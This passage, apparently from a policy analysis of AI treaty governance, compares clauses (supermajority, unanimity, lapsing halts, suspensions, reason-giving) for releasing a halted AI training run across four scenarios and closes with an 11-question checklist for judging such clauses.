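| Case and members for release | Combined clause | Eight votes, no time limit | Unanimity | Halt lapses after 30 days |
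|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test (11) | Days 17 to 47, then from day 75 | Day 3 | When the last objector agrees | Day 30 |
| Real danger (9, later 11) | Days 47 to 77 only | Day 2 | Never | Day 30 |
| Outside rival (10) | Not unless a country leaves | Day 5 | Not unless a country leaves | Day 30 |
| Disputed result (7) | Stays stopped | Stays stopped | Stays stopped | Day 30 |

The simple-majority clause does best when the test is faulty, because it saves the developer 42 idle days. It is also the clearest of the four clauses and gives governments little to argue about. But in the second case, it lets nine members permanently release a dangerous model based on the developer's own study.

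Unanimity protects against that danger better than the combined clause, because the developer would have to win over every member, not just two more. It also needs no reviewer, custodian or way of measuring computation. In the faulty-test case, however, one stubborn member can keep the harmless run stopped.

The halt that lapses releases the run in every case, even when the result is disputed and eight of the 15 members want to keep the run stopped. Its advantage is that a government worried about a rival can wait 30 days instead of leaving the treaty. But Finke warns that developers confident a limit will expire can use the time to prepare for a faster restart.

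The combined clause is probably the best of the four for a council that has reliable laboratories, independent reviewers and real control of the weights. Without them, lines 2 and 3 are mostly formalities. A new council that can verify little might do better to start with a plain 12-vote rule and add suspensions later.

### The four devices compared

| Device | Who takes the blame | Risk of routine override | Speed | Main way of failing |
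|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Many members share a bad release, while a few are exposed for blocking a good one | Low, unless members trade votes | Slow when the last votes are hard to find | Members rewrite the test instead |
| Time-limited suspension | Members can present a release as a postponement | High if extensions are easy | Quick to agree | The developer finishes the dangerous work before the end date |
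| Sunset and renewal vote | Members take responsibility again, if each vote is separate and named | Low if each renewal is harder, high if a notice is enough | Quick at first, then slower | Renewal becomes a habit or a bargaining chip |
| Reason-giving requirement | Clear if the reasons are specific | Low if a reviewer can reject them, high otherwise | Adds up to 17 days in the combined clause | Reasons become boilerplate |

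### Where the devices conflict

Publishing reasons before the vote helps lobbyists as well as critics. Under the combined clause, the developer has three days to find out which argument a wavering member doubts and to lobby her. A sealed annex protects dangerous technical details but doesn't prevent this lobbying, and shortening the three days would reduce useful criticism too.

A short suspension can expire before a slow safety review ends. In the faulty-test case, the deciding evidence arrived 28 days after the suspension ended. The council could allow a 90-day suspension with the same 5% compute allowance, which wouldn't permit any more training. But the longer suspension would give thieves three times as long to steal the weights, and members might stop paying attention.

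Requiring support from every bloc also makes false alarms harder to correct. Under a plain ten-vote rule, six members are needed to block an override, but under line 3 four members of the same bloc are enough. A bloc that votes together therefore has an unstated veto over every release.

Requiring a revision of the test after a second override can distort the vote on that override. A member who trusts the test may refuse a justified override to keep the test from being reopened, while a member who dislikes the test has a reason to approve an unjustified one. Reviewing the test after every third halt, whatever the council decided, would remove both incentives.

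A condition that is easy to check may be a poor measure of the danger, as with the Sanders bills. Finke finds the same trade-off among other conditions for relaxing AI limits. The combined clause uses a simple score to stop a run and a reviewed judgment to release it, so governments can more easily agree that a halt has begun than that it should end.

### A checklist for judging a clause

The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

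1. What happens if nobody votes? If the run resumes, the other protections may never come into use.
2. Who can prevent the trigger from firing? Look for anyone who can delay a test, withhold a certificate or exempt a model.
3. How many votes does it take to change the test? If it takes fewer than an override, treat that number as the real requirement.
4. What is the smallest group that can release a run, and the smallest that can block a release? Count again with blocs, absences and vacant seats.
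5. How much training can the developer do during a release? If the clause limits only days, calculate the answer from the number of chips.
6. Who holds the model when the release ends, and what may they do with it?
7. Can someone outside the council reject its reasons before the run restarts?
8. Whose names become public, and when? Check refusals and absences as well as approvals.
9. Is the fifth override harder to get than the first?
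10. What can a frightened government do short of leaving the treaty, and does a halt still bind it during the notice period?
11. What happens to one harmless run and one dangerous run under the clause? If they end the same way whatever members learn, the clause makes no use of the evidence.
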